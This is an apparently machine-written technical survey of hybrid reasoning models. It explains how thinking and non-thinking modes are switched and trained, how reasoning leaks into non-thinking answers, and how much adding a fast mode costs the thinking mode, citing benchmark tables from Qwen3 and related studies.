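# Switching Between Fast and Slow Thinking in Reasoning Models, and What the Training Does to Long Reasoning

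## Thinking modes and how they are switched

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and it sits between a marker that opens the thinking and a marker that closes it. In thinking mode, a model writes a long trace before its answer. Many current models also have a non-thinking mode, in which they answer without a trace. A hybrid model offers both modes from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

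A trace reads more like scratch paper than an explanation. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search, with reflection, backtracking and self-checking, and distinguishes it from the orderly solution that follows the closing marker. Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, printed part of a trace from a model he had asked for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The trace covers the beak, wings, wheels and pedals before the first line of code appears.

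OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the models that made reasoning traces standard, write a trace for every question, however easy. *AdaptThink* (2025), a paper on teaching models when to think, describes this as wasteful for simple problems that ordinary chat models solve without a trace. Unneeded traces take time and add to the bill. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the company bills as output although the user never sees them. The extra reasoning also doesn't always improve the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues that includes 72 domains where thinking brings little or no benefit. Algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games generally gain from more reasoning, but simple factual questions gain little, and sometimes the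 answers get worse.

On hard mathematics, the trace improves accuracy enough to justify its length. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small hybrid model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. The model solved 74% in thinking mode and 17% in non-thinking mode, and its thinking-mode responses were about six times as long. Users therefore had reason to want both modes, which for a while meant running two models, one for chat and one for reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents merging the two into one model as a way to remove the need to switch between them, though the team returned to separate models in July 2025.

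### The switch at token level

Before a chat model receives a question, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Suppose the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the prompt contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that closes the turn, and it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model itself writes the opening thinking marker and works out that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is seven times 21. It then writes the closing thinking marker and gives the answer, 21.

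The non-thinking prompt matches the thinking prompt token for token up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template then adds an empty think block, which consists of an opening thinking marker, a blank line, and a closing thinking marker. The model has learned that an answer follows the closing marker, so it writes the answer next.

Nothing else changes. The weights are the same, and no separate setting inside the network records which mode is on. Zhu and colleagues say the non-thinking template hides the model's reasoning ability rather than removing it. The template therefore makes long reasoning much less likely but doesn't prevent it. A model can still reason at length in the visible answer, after the closing marker, which is called thinking leakage. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide to the Gemini models, describes a similar effect, noting that with thinking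 set to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output.

### An empty block on a model that never trained with one

Qwen3's developers trained it to respond to the empty block. In April 2025 Ma and colleagues showed that the trick also works without such training. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on text generated by R1. It always thinks by default. They filled in its thinking block with one dummy sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," closed the block, and let the model continue.

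They scored the results by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, the dummy block matched full thinking at every *k* while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, it scored lower at *k* = 1 but caught up as *k* grew. Where a proof checker could pick out the correct attempt, sampling many short answers in parallel outperformed thinking and needed only a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens.

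In the paper's best-known result, the dummy block scored 51.3 on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition with a limit of 700 tokens, while full thinking scored 28.9. The researchers imposed the limit by cutting the response off at 700 tokens and forcing a final answer. A trace that would have run to thousands of tokens loses most of its usefulness when cut off there, so the comparison mainly shows that a truncated trace is worse than a short complete solution. At around 3,500 tokens, full thinking scored higher on the first attempt.

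In a comparison that matters more for hybrid models, Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as the reasoning model but no special training in long reasoning. On theorem proving, AIME and coding, the reasoning model with its thinking bypassed did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct. Training on long traces had apparently improved the short answers too, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in more than the traces. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the dummy block hardly shortened the responses, perhaps because the model did its reasoning in the answer.

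*AdaptThink* dropped the dummy sentence and forced the model's first token to be the closing marker, which leaves the thinking block empty. On simple problems, the model did at least as well with an empty block as with a thinking trace. The trace helped notably only on challenging problems.

### Switches, levels and budgets

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to switch between modes, distinguishes three forms of control. The most common is an on/off switch, as in Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The second is a choice of effort levels, such as low, medium and high in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B. The third is a token budget, which caps the length of the trace, as in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

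Software can enforce a budget exactly by inserting the closing marker when the trace reaches the limit, as Ma and colleagues did. Companies are often less strict, and Google Cloud calls the budget on its Gemini 2.5 models a soft limit. Effort levels are even less exact. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes them as relative guidelines, not token guarantees. They may also affect more than the trace. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files its coding agent reads and how much the agent checks before reporting back. A model at low effort is therefore not the same as a model in non-thinking mode, and results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

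Often the user, or the programmer who sends the request, chooses the mode. Willison reported that Qwen3, at its release, had thinking on by default and let users switch modes by typing a short command in the message. Ordinary wording can also work. In *Steering thinking*, Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage a trace, or asking for a direct answer to discourage one.

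A router can choose the mode by estimating how hard a question is before any answer begins. Some routers are small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, while in other systems the language model itself rates the question first. The model can also choose the mode as it responds. Ning and colleagues describe methods that put instructions for choosing a mode into the prompt, and others that start in the fast mode and switch to the slow one when a warning sign appears, such as the word "wait" or a run of tokens the model is very uncertain about. Developers can also train the choice into the weights, with rewards that favour short answers when they suffice.

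### What current products offer

By late 2026, several of the strongest models no longer had an option to turn thinking off. The table shows whether thinking can be turned off in the leading model families and some of their cheaper variants.

| Model | Control | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Effort levels; the model decides when to think | No |
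| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Effort levels | Only the thinking before the response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Effort levels | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Effort levels | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Effort levels, including "none" | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Low, medium, high | No such level on offer |
| Qwen3.5 | On/off switch | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | On/off switch; low, high, max | Yes |
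| Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Low, high, max | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | On/off switch | Yes |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page that lists what each model accepts. OpenAI's reasoning guide covers the two GPT-6.2 models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers the cheaper ones. Google Cloud lists three levels for Gemini 4 Argon. The list leaves out "minimal", the setting closest to zero on some smaller Gemini models. The Qwen row comes from Ning and colleagues, who tested Qwen3.5 in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes thinking as on by default, at high effort. Moonshot AI sets Kimi K3 to maximum effort unless the user asks for less.

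Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot let users turn thinking off only in cheaper or older models, while DeepSeek allows it across its V4 line. Where a company has removed this option, telling the model not to think may not work. Anthropic reports in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above, although such instructions usually worked on the model's predecessor.

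These models can still answer without a reasoning trace, however. Under what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides for each request whether to think at all, and it may answer a simple request with no thinking block. The user no longer controls when this happens. Where a model does allow thinking to be turned off, doing so can have side effects besides weaker reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled occasionally writes a tool call, an instruction meant for other software, as plain text in its visible reply.

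### How researchers test and train the two modes

Most experiments on hybrid models report scores on some of the same few benchmarks:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets 30 problems a year across two papers, each with a whole-number answer.
- MATH500 consists of 500 high-school mathematics problems, most of them easier than AIME.
- GPQA poses graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and researchers usually use its 198-question Diamond subset.
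- LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems and grades a solution by running it.

AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A gap of two or three points therefore means little unless the researchers sampled each problem many times.

Two kinds of training come up throughout. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already works and trains it further on example prompts paired with written responses. For every token of a response, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the text before it. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, training minimises the loss

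$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens that do not. Setting it to 0 is called loss masking. The model still reads a masked token but does not learn to produce it. Masking can matter in hybrid models. If a training example contains an empty think block and the developer leaves it unmasked, the model learns to write empty blocks itself and may do so even when the user wants a trace.

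Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies no written responses. The model generates its own, known as rollouts, and a rule checks each final answer, typically awarding 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model generates a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm gives rollout $i$ the advantage

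$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Zhu and colleagues used groups of five. If two of the five are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are correct, or all five wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

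The basic reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it or whether the reasoning stayed between the thinking markers or continued into the reply. Whatever kind of text tends to precede correct answers becomes more common.

Both methods change the weights, which a hybrid model shares between its two modes. Training the fast mode therefore also changes the slow one, and the central question is whether the slow mode remains as good as it was. The results of Ma and colleagues give some reason to expect either answer. If long reasoning and short answers use the same skill, practice at one could well improve the other. But only a few tokens in the prompt separate the modes, so a model that learns to skip the reasoning trace in fast mode might start skipping it in slow mode too.

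## Training both modes into one model with supervised examples

A hybrid model has to learn two ways of responding and which one to use for a given prompt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how the Qwen team teaches this. The team put its largest models through four stages of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from general text. The first two stages teach long reasoning, the third adds the non-thinking mode, and the fourth trains both modes.

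### Qwen3's four stages

The first stage is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with checkable answers, and removed those that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, generated the traces, and the team discarded any that ended in a wrong answer, repeated themselves or looked like guesswork. The team kept this stage small to give the model the basic patterns of reasoning and leave room for improvement in the second stage.

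That second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems. Over 170 training steps, the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024.

Mode fusion comes third. It is more supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture of two kinds of example.

| | Thinking examples | Non-thinking examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The problems from the first stage | Coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, question answering, role-play and other tasks |
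| Responses | Written by the stage-two model itself, then filtered | Direct answers, checked against automatically generated checklists |
| Flag in the prompt | "Think", or no flag | "No think" |
| Thinking block | A full reasoning trace | Empty |

The team used the model's own traces to keep the extra fine-tuning from damaging the reasoning it had just trained. A model gives a high probability to text it wrote, so the loss on that text is low and training on it should move the weights relatively little. Some thinking examples carry no flag, which makes thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team placed several flags at random, and the example response uses the mode set by the last one. The chat template's off switch works because the non-thinking examples contain an empty thinking block.

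The token budget was a by-product of fusion. When a trace reaches the user's limit, software inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far because time is short, followed by the closing marker. The model then answers, although the team never trained it to work from unfinished traces. The team reasons that a model that can answer after a full trace and after an empty block can also handle the cases in between. Fusion may not be necessary for this, since Ma and colleagues also cut traces short on a model that had never trained on empty blocks. In Qwen3, scores on mathematics, coding and science rose smoothly as the budget grew.

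The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, and it partly rewards the model for obeying the flags. The team measured the effect with ThinkFollow, an in-house test that inserts flags at random points in a conversation and checks whether the model switches modes. The supervised examples taught Qwen3-32B to switch, but not reliably. It scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the fourth stage.

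Most of the smaller Qwen3 models, including the 4B, 8B and 14B versions, were instead trained by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model first trained on the larger models' responses in both modes. It then wrote its own responses in one mode or the other, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. An 8B model scored 74.4 on AIME 2024 after this second step, which took 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU hours and produced a score of 67.6. The small models learn both modes through distillation and, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), learn to respond directly after the empty block. Researchers outside Alibaba mostly experiment on these small models, so any leakage they find may come from the distillation as well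 as from fusion.

### How cleanly the modes separate

A model can obey the switch to non-thinking mode and still reason in its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by running Qwen3-8B in both modes and counting tokens and reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no thinking mode.

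| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Accuracy | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| | Mean length (tokens) | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| | Reflection words | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| | Mean length (tokens) | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| | Reflection words | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| GPQA | Accuracy | 59.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |
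| | Mean length (tokens) | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| | Reflection words | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

The word counts are totals over all responses. (The paper's text gives the figure of 646 for AIME 2024, but its tables list it under MATH500.) The switch clearly reduces the number of reflection words. The non-thinking answers contain at most 1.5% as many as the thinking ones, but they still contain some and are longer than the baseline's answers.

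One AIME problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle shows the leak. Qwen3-8B found the correct answer, 113, in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, it left the thinking block empty and began a numbered solution in the visible answer, then wrote "Wait — this is not correct", continued, and gave the wrong answer, 51.

To check whether such words indicate actual reasoning, the researchers had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, sort responses from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B into three classes: no reasoning, implicit reasoning (an empty block but reasoning in the visible answer) and explicit reasoning. It classified 92–100% of non-thinking answers as implicit reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark.

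This figure is hard to interpret because *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports the same percentages but describes them as covering only the non-thinking answers that the word count had already flagged. In the follow-up, Qwen3-4B averages 0.12 reflection words per non-thinking answer on MATH500, so at least 88% of those answers contain none. If the judge rated only flagged answers, we can learn little from its verdicts about a typical answer.

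It is also unclear what the judge counted as reasoning. The prompt in the triangle example includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so the user asked for some working in the answer. In the follow-up, the judge consistently returned "no reasoning" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model used 703 tokens per answer, far more than it takes to state a result. It was presumably writing out steps too, in a tidier style.

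Another weakness of the baseline is its age. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to the generation before Qwen3, so part of the gap in length and accuracy may come from differences in general training. Wang and colleagues explain that no text-only Qwen3 chat model was available at the time. One has since appeared, and the hybrid's non-thinking answers are short compared with its answers. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 63%, while the hybrid Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode averaged 4,636 tokens and solved 21%.

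Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found similar behaviour in several recent models sold as "Instruct", which write thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts on AIME-style questions. He concludes that accuracy scores for such models mean little without token counts. A plain chat model is therefore no longer a fixed standard for a direct answer. In a fairer test, which trained hybrid and single-mode models from the same base, the hybrid's non-thinking answers were still longer.

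### Four features of the training data

Wang and colleagues also tested which training choices make the non-thinking mode more concise. They fine-tuned two chat models that had no thinking mode, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The thinking examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and the non-thinking examples were solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems. The researchers varied the amount of data, whether both kinds of example used the same questions, the share of non-thinking examples, and the order of training.

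The next table shows three of these, giving the Qwen model's mean answer length in non-thinking mode on MATH500, with accuracy in brackets. "Paired" data contains both a thinking and a non-thinking response to each question. "Mixed" training shuffles the thinking and non-thinking examples together, while "two-phase" training uses only thinking examples first, then the mixture.

| Examples | Mixed, paired | Mixed, unpaired | Two-phase, paired |
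|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 1,598 (54.3%) | 870 (47.3%) |
| 40,000 | 1,438 (62.1%) | 943 (61.8%) | 799 (43.5%) |
| 80,000 | 1,086 (63.2%) | 885 (56.1%) | 640 (51.9%) |
| 140,000 | 776 (63.9%) | – | 586 (63.6%) |

More data had the clearest benefit. Increasing the number of paired examples from 20,000 to 140,000 shortened the non-thinking answers by almost two thirds and slightly raised accuracy. Thinking-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 18% to 36%. The effect was weaker outside mathematics. On GPQA, the non-thinking answers shortened only from 5,503 to 4,583 tokens, and the Llama model's answers got longer again at the largest scale.

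Using different questions for the two modes also shortened the Qwen model's answers, but it lowered accuracy by six or seven points at 20,000 and 80,000 examples. It made almost no difference to the length of Llama's answers. Qwen's shorter answers could come from the greater variety of questions rather than from keeping the modes apart, because an unpaired set covers about twice as many questions as a paired set of the same size.

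SK Telecom gives the opposite advice in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean-English model. The company fine-tuned a chat model and a reasoning model separately, merged them, and then trained the merged model on identical prompts answered in both modes to stop it from writing verbose thoughts in non-thinking mode. This is reasonable, because when the prompt is the same, only the mode signal can explain why the responses differ. A merged model that already has both skills may also need different data from a chat model that is just learning to reason. On the present evidence, pairing the two modes on the same prompts has only a weak effect, whether good or bad.

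Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of thinking to non-thinking examples while keeping the total at 80,000. At 2:1, the Qwen model's non-thinking answers on MATH500 averaged 1,121 tokens. At 1:2, they averaged 761 tokens and reached their highest accuracy, 66.8%. At 1:4, they got no shorter. Thinking-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as the share of non-thinking data rose, from 31% at 2:1 to 25% at 1:2 and 21% at 1:4. Because the total was fixed, each added non-thinking example displaced a thinking one, so the drop may only reflect having fewer thinking examples to train on.

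Two-phase training, which follows the order Qwen used, produced the shortest answers at every scale. At 20,000 to 80,000 examples, however, its accuracy in non-thinking mode was 11 to 19 points lower than with mixed training. At 140,000 examples, the Qwen model gave shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but the Llama model still lost seven points. The paper presents two-phase training as an improvement that leaves thinking-mode accuracy intact, which is true on MATH500.

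### The combined recipe

The researchers' final recipe uses 140,000 paired examples in two phases. They kept the pairs because unpaired data uses each question only once, which would have limited the dataset's size. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, the recipe cut non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63% in non-thinking mode and 86% in thinking mode.

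The recipe changes both the amount of data and the order, but the earlier table lets us separate their effects. Of the 500 tokens saved, about 310 come from the larger dataset, the simplest of the four factors, and 190 from the two-phase order.

The claim that the recipe "maintains accuracy" also needs a qualification. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 75% on MATH500 with answers of about 610 to 640 tokens. Afterward, its non-thinking answers were about as long, but its accuracy was 12 points lower. Llama's non-thinking accuracy was about the same before and after. The NuminaMath solutions apparently taught Qwen a worse way of answering than the one it already had.

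On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, the recipe cut the length of non-thinking answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy dropped from 81% to 61%. The longer answers had contained leaked reasoning that helped the model answer correctly. A developer who removes leakage should expect to lose some accuracy unless the model also learns to give better short answers. The recipe also left some leakage in place. Across all 57 subjects of MMLU, the trained model's non-thinking answers averaged 1,548 tokens, compared with 268 for the original chat model.

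Wang and colleagues suggest that two-phase training helps because, in mixed training, the long traces dominate the weight updates and interfere with learning to be brief. If the model trains on traces first, the second phase only has to teach it when to reason. They call this interpretation plausible but did not test it.

*Path-Lock Expert* offers some indirect support for the idea that the two modes interfere through shared weights. It gives each mode its own copy of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and shares the rest. The mode flag selects one copy for the whole response. If shared weights cause interference, this separation should help, and it did on AIME 2024. Compared with the earlier group's supervised recipe on the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model and data, non-thinking answers shrank from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and accuracy rose from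 35% to 45%. Thinking-mode accuracy changed by little more than a point. The results elsewhere are less consistent. On GPQA, the Qwen2.5 version wrote longer non-thinking answers than the ordinary model, 3,857 tokens against 2,910, and was no more accurate. The design also adds parameters, which could account for part of the gain.

Leakage also grows when developers train a finished hybrid model only in non-thinking mode, so interference from thinking examples cannot fully explain it. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three small hybrid models this way and measured how far their internal activations in non-thinking mode moved toward those of thinking mode. Reinforcement learning produced such a shift, consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning moved the two Qwen models more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy.

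### Whether words such as "wait" measure reasoning

Much of the evidence on leakage consists of counts of a few words that are common in reasoning traces and rare in ordinary answers. These words are easy to count, but a high count could mean that the text has the style of a trace, that it contains a lot of reasoning, or that the reasoning is good.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, provide the best evidence on the last of these. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models on six benchmarks, and GPT-4o labelled each for nine behaviours. For each behaviour $b$ they calculated

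$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

Thinking models corrected earlier steps, tested hypotheses and voiced doubt much more often than ordinary chat models did. Self-correction, for example, appeared in 21–55% of thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3–15% of chat models' responses. These three behaviours correspond fairly well to "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", so reflection words do identify thinking-style text.

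Words such as "hmm" and "wait" are a poor guide to whether the reasoning succeeds. In text-only models, responses that voiced doubt were correct 14 points less often than other responses. Hypothesis testing made a difference of one point, and self-correction was associated with a gain of 12. Question difficulty confounds these comparisons, because hard questions cause both doubt and errors. The researchers therefore sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem. In thinking mode, doubt then made no difference, while self-correction was associated with a gain of 27 points. Counting "hmm" and "wait" together therefore mixes doubt with self-correction, which is the more useful behaviour.

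These are associations, and the judge that assigned the labels could see the correct answer. Seeing the answer could inflate the lift of some behaviours, especially confidence that matches the strength of the argument, which had one of the highest lifts.

Counting reflection words does not measure the amount of reasoning well either. Wang and colleagues trained Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, once on thinking examples alone and once with their hybrid recipe. In thinking mode on MATH500, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy (92.0% and 92.5%) and length (3,411 and 3,448 tokens), but the first used 9,502 reflection words and the second 61,706. Long answers can also contain almost no reflection words, as the 3,857-token GPQA answers in *Path-Lock Expert* did.

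Liu and Honavar also found, more directly, that reflection words can increase without a matching gain in accuracy. Across their trained models, a higher density of reflection words was associated with higher non-thinking accuracy. But when they pushed an untrained model's activations toward the thinking state as it wrote, this added 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words per point of accuracy gained as training did.

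A fall in reflection words, such as the one from 5,917 to 522, is thus good evidence that the style of the answers changed, but length and accuracy are needed to tell whether the reasoning changed too. The count is also noisy. When Wang and colleagues evaluated their recipe in a second run, it was 1,535, with length and accuracy almost unchanged.

### Other failures in non-thinking answers

Leaked reasoning is one of several flaws that can make a non-thinking answer worse to read. *Beyond Correctness*, from a separate group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 configurations of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with thinking on and off. Its benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts with images. A judge model checked only the visible answers for four failures: leaked reasoning, needless repetition, self-contradiction, and "performative" reasoning, which looks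 like analysis but does not support the conclusion.

All 25 configurations failed more often with thinking off, 17 of them by more than 20 percentage points. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, failing in 49.6% of answers with thinking off and 1.0% with thinking on. The corresponding rates were 22.1% and 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 5.3% and 2.5% for GPT-5.4. Leaked reasoning was the most common failure overall.

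Ordinary users would see different rates, because the researchers chose prompts that provoke failures. They focused particularly on difficult non-thinking responses, which probably widens the gap between the modes. Thinking mode also has a built-in advantage because a model can put its drafts and corrections in the trace, which the judge does not read. The differences between models are more informative because every model faced the same prompts. They show that switching thinking off does not have to cause a high failure rate.

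Increasing model size reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate in thinking mode fell from 22% for the 4B model to 4% for the largest, at 397B. In non-thinking mode, it fell from 46% to 29% at 27B and then stopped improving.

The group also tried to train the failures away, using GRPO on two small Qwen3-VL models in non-thinking mode. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for leaked reasoning, 0.05 for repetition and 0.02 for each of the other failures, with the total penalty capped at 0.1. A wrong answer earned nothing. When every rollout in a group is correct, even these small penalties have a strong effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group of rollouts. For example, if all five rollouts are correct and two leak reasoning, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives the clean answers an advantage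 of +0.82 and the leaking ones −1.22.

Training on correctness alone made the answers harder to read. The failure rate rose from 44% to 52% in the 4B model and from 37% to 44% in the 8B model. With the penalties, it fell to 38% in the 4B model and 30% in the 8B model. Compared with correctness-only training, the penalties lowered average accuracy on ten other benchmarks by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, another sign that leaked reasoning is somewhat useful.

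Even then, both models failed far more often than in thinking mode, where their failure rates were 22% and 16%. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that the habits may come from noisy or inconsistent training examples, and that developers may need to correct them before reinforcement learning strengthens them.

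## What adding a non-thinking mode costs the thinking mode

Merging the modes could also weaken the thinking mode. Researchers have measured mostly small losses, up to about four points on hard mathematics. Much of that loss may have other causes, such as the use of fewer thinking examples in training.

### Qwen3-32B before and after fusion

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B in thinking mode after stage two (reasoning reinforcement learning), stage three (mode fusion) and stage four (general reinforcement learning).

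| Benchmark | Tests | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling tools | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | Calling tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
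| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF | Following instructions in several languages | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| LengthCtrl (in-house) | Writing to a set length | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house) | Spotting false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

Scores on competition mathematics and programming fell, scores on knowledge and science barely changed, and nearly everything else improved. Most of the drop on AIME happened during fusion, while slightly more than half of the drop on LiveCodeBench happened in the final stage, after fusion.

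The drop in the AIME score is probably real but barely large enough to detect. The team sampled each of the 30 problems 64 times, so each score is based on 1,920 responses. The standard error from sampling noise is at most 1.2 points for the difference between two scores. The 1.9-point drop at fusion is about one and a half times that, and the total drop of 2.4 points is about twice that. The total drop is equivalent to less than one problem out of 30.

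Qwen's developers acknowledge the decline on difficult tasks. They conjecture that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted this in exchange for versatility. This explanation doesn't attribute the decline to the non-thinking mode itself, but we can't tell from the table whether it is right. In stage three, general tasks such as translation and role-play appeared only in the non-thinking examples, so the model was trained on the new mode and the new tasks together. Separating their effects would require a training run in which the model answers the general tasks with a reasoning trace.

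Because of this overlap, the non-thinking examples probably also helped the thinking mode in some respects. During fusion, thinking-mode scores rose by 10.9 points on CounterFactQA, 8.0 on LengthCtrl and 5.4 on IFEval. The thinking examples were not about such tasks, so the skills most likely came from the non-thinking data and carried over through the shared weights. These gains are worth a two-point loss on AIME for a developer who wants a general assistant, but not for one who wants a mathematics model.

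### Hybrid and single-mode models from one base

Training models with and without a second mode isolates its effect better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 model three times on 80,000 examples: once on thinking examples alone, once on non-thinking examples alone, and once on a shuffled mixture of the two in a ratio of five to four.

| | Thinking only | Hybrid, thinking mode | Non-thinking only | Hybrid, non-thinking mode |
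|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy | 86.66% | 86.12% | 53.10% | 77.42% |
| MATH500 length (tokens) | 4,341 | 4,539 | 430 | 2,971 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 33.33% | 29.33% | 2.33% | 5.00% |
| AIME 2024 length (tokens) | 12,325 | 12,615 | 583 | 854 |

The paper concludes from the first two columns that thinking-mode ability is unaffected. The MATH500 scores support this, since the half-point gap is no larger than sampling noise. The four-point gap on AIME is harder to interpret. The percentages are consistent with ten answers to each of the 30 problems, which would mean the hybrid got 88 of 300 answers right and the thinking-only model got 100. If we treat the answers as independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least four points about three times in ten.

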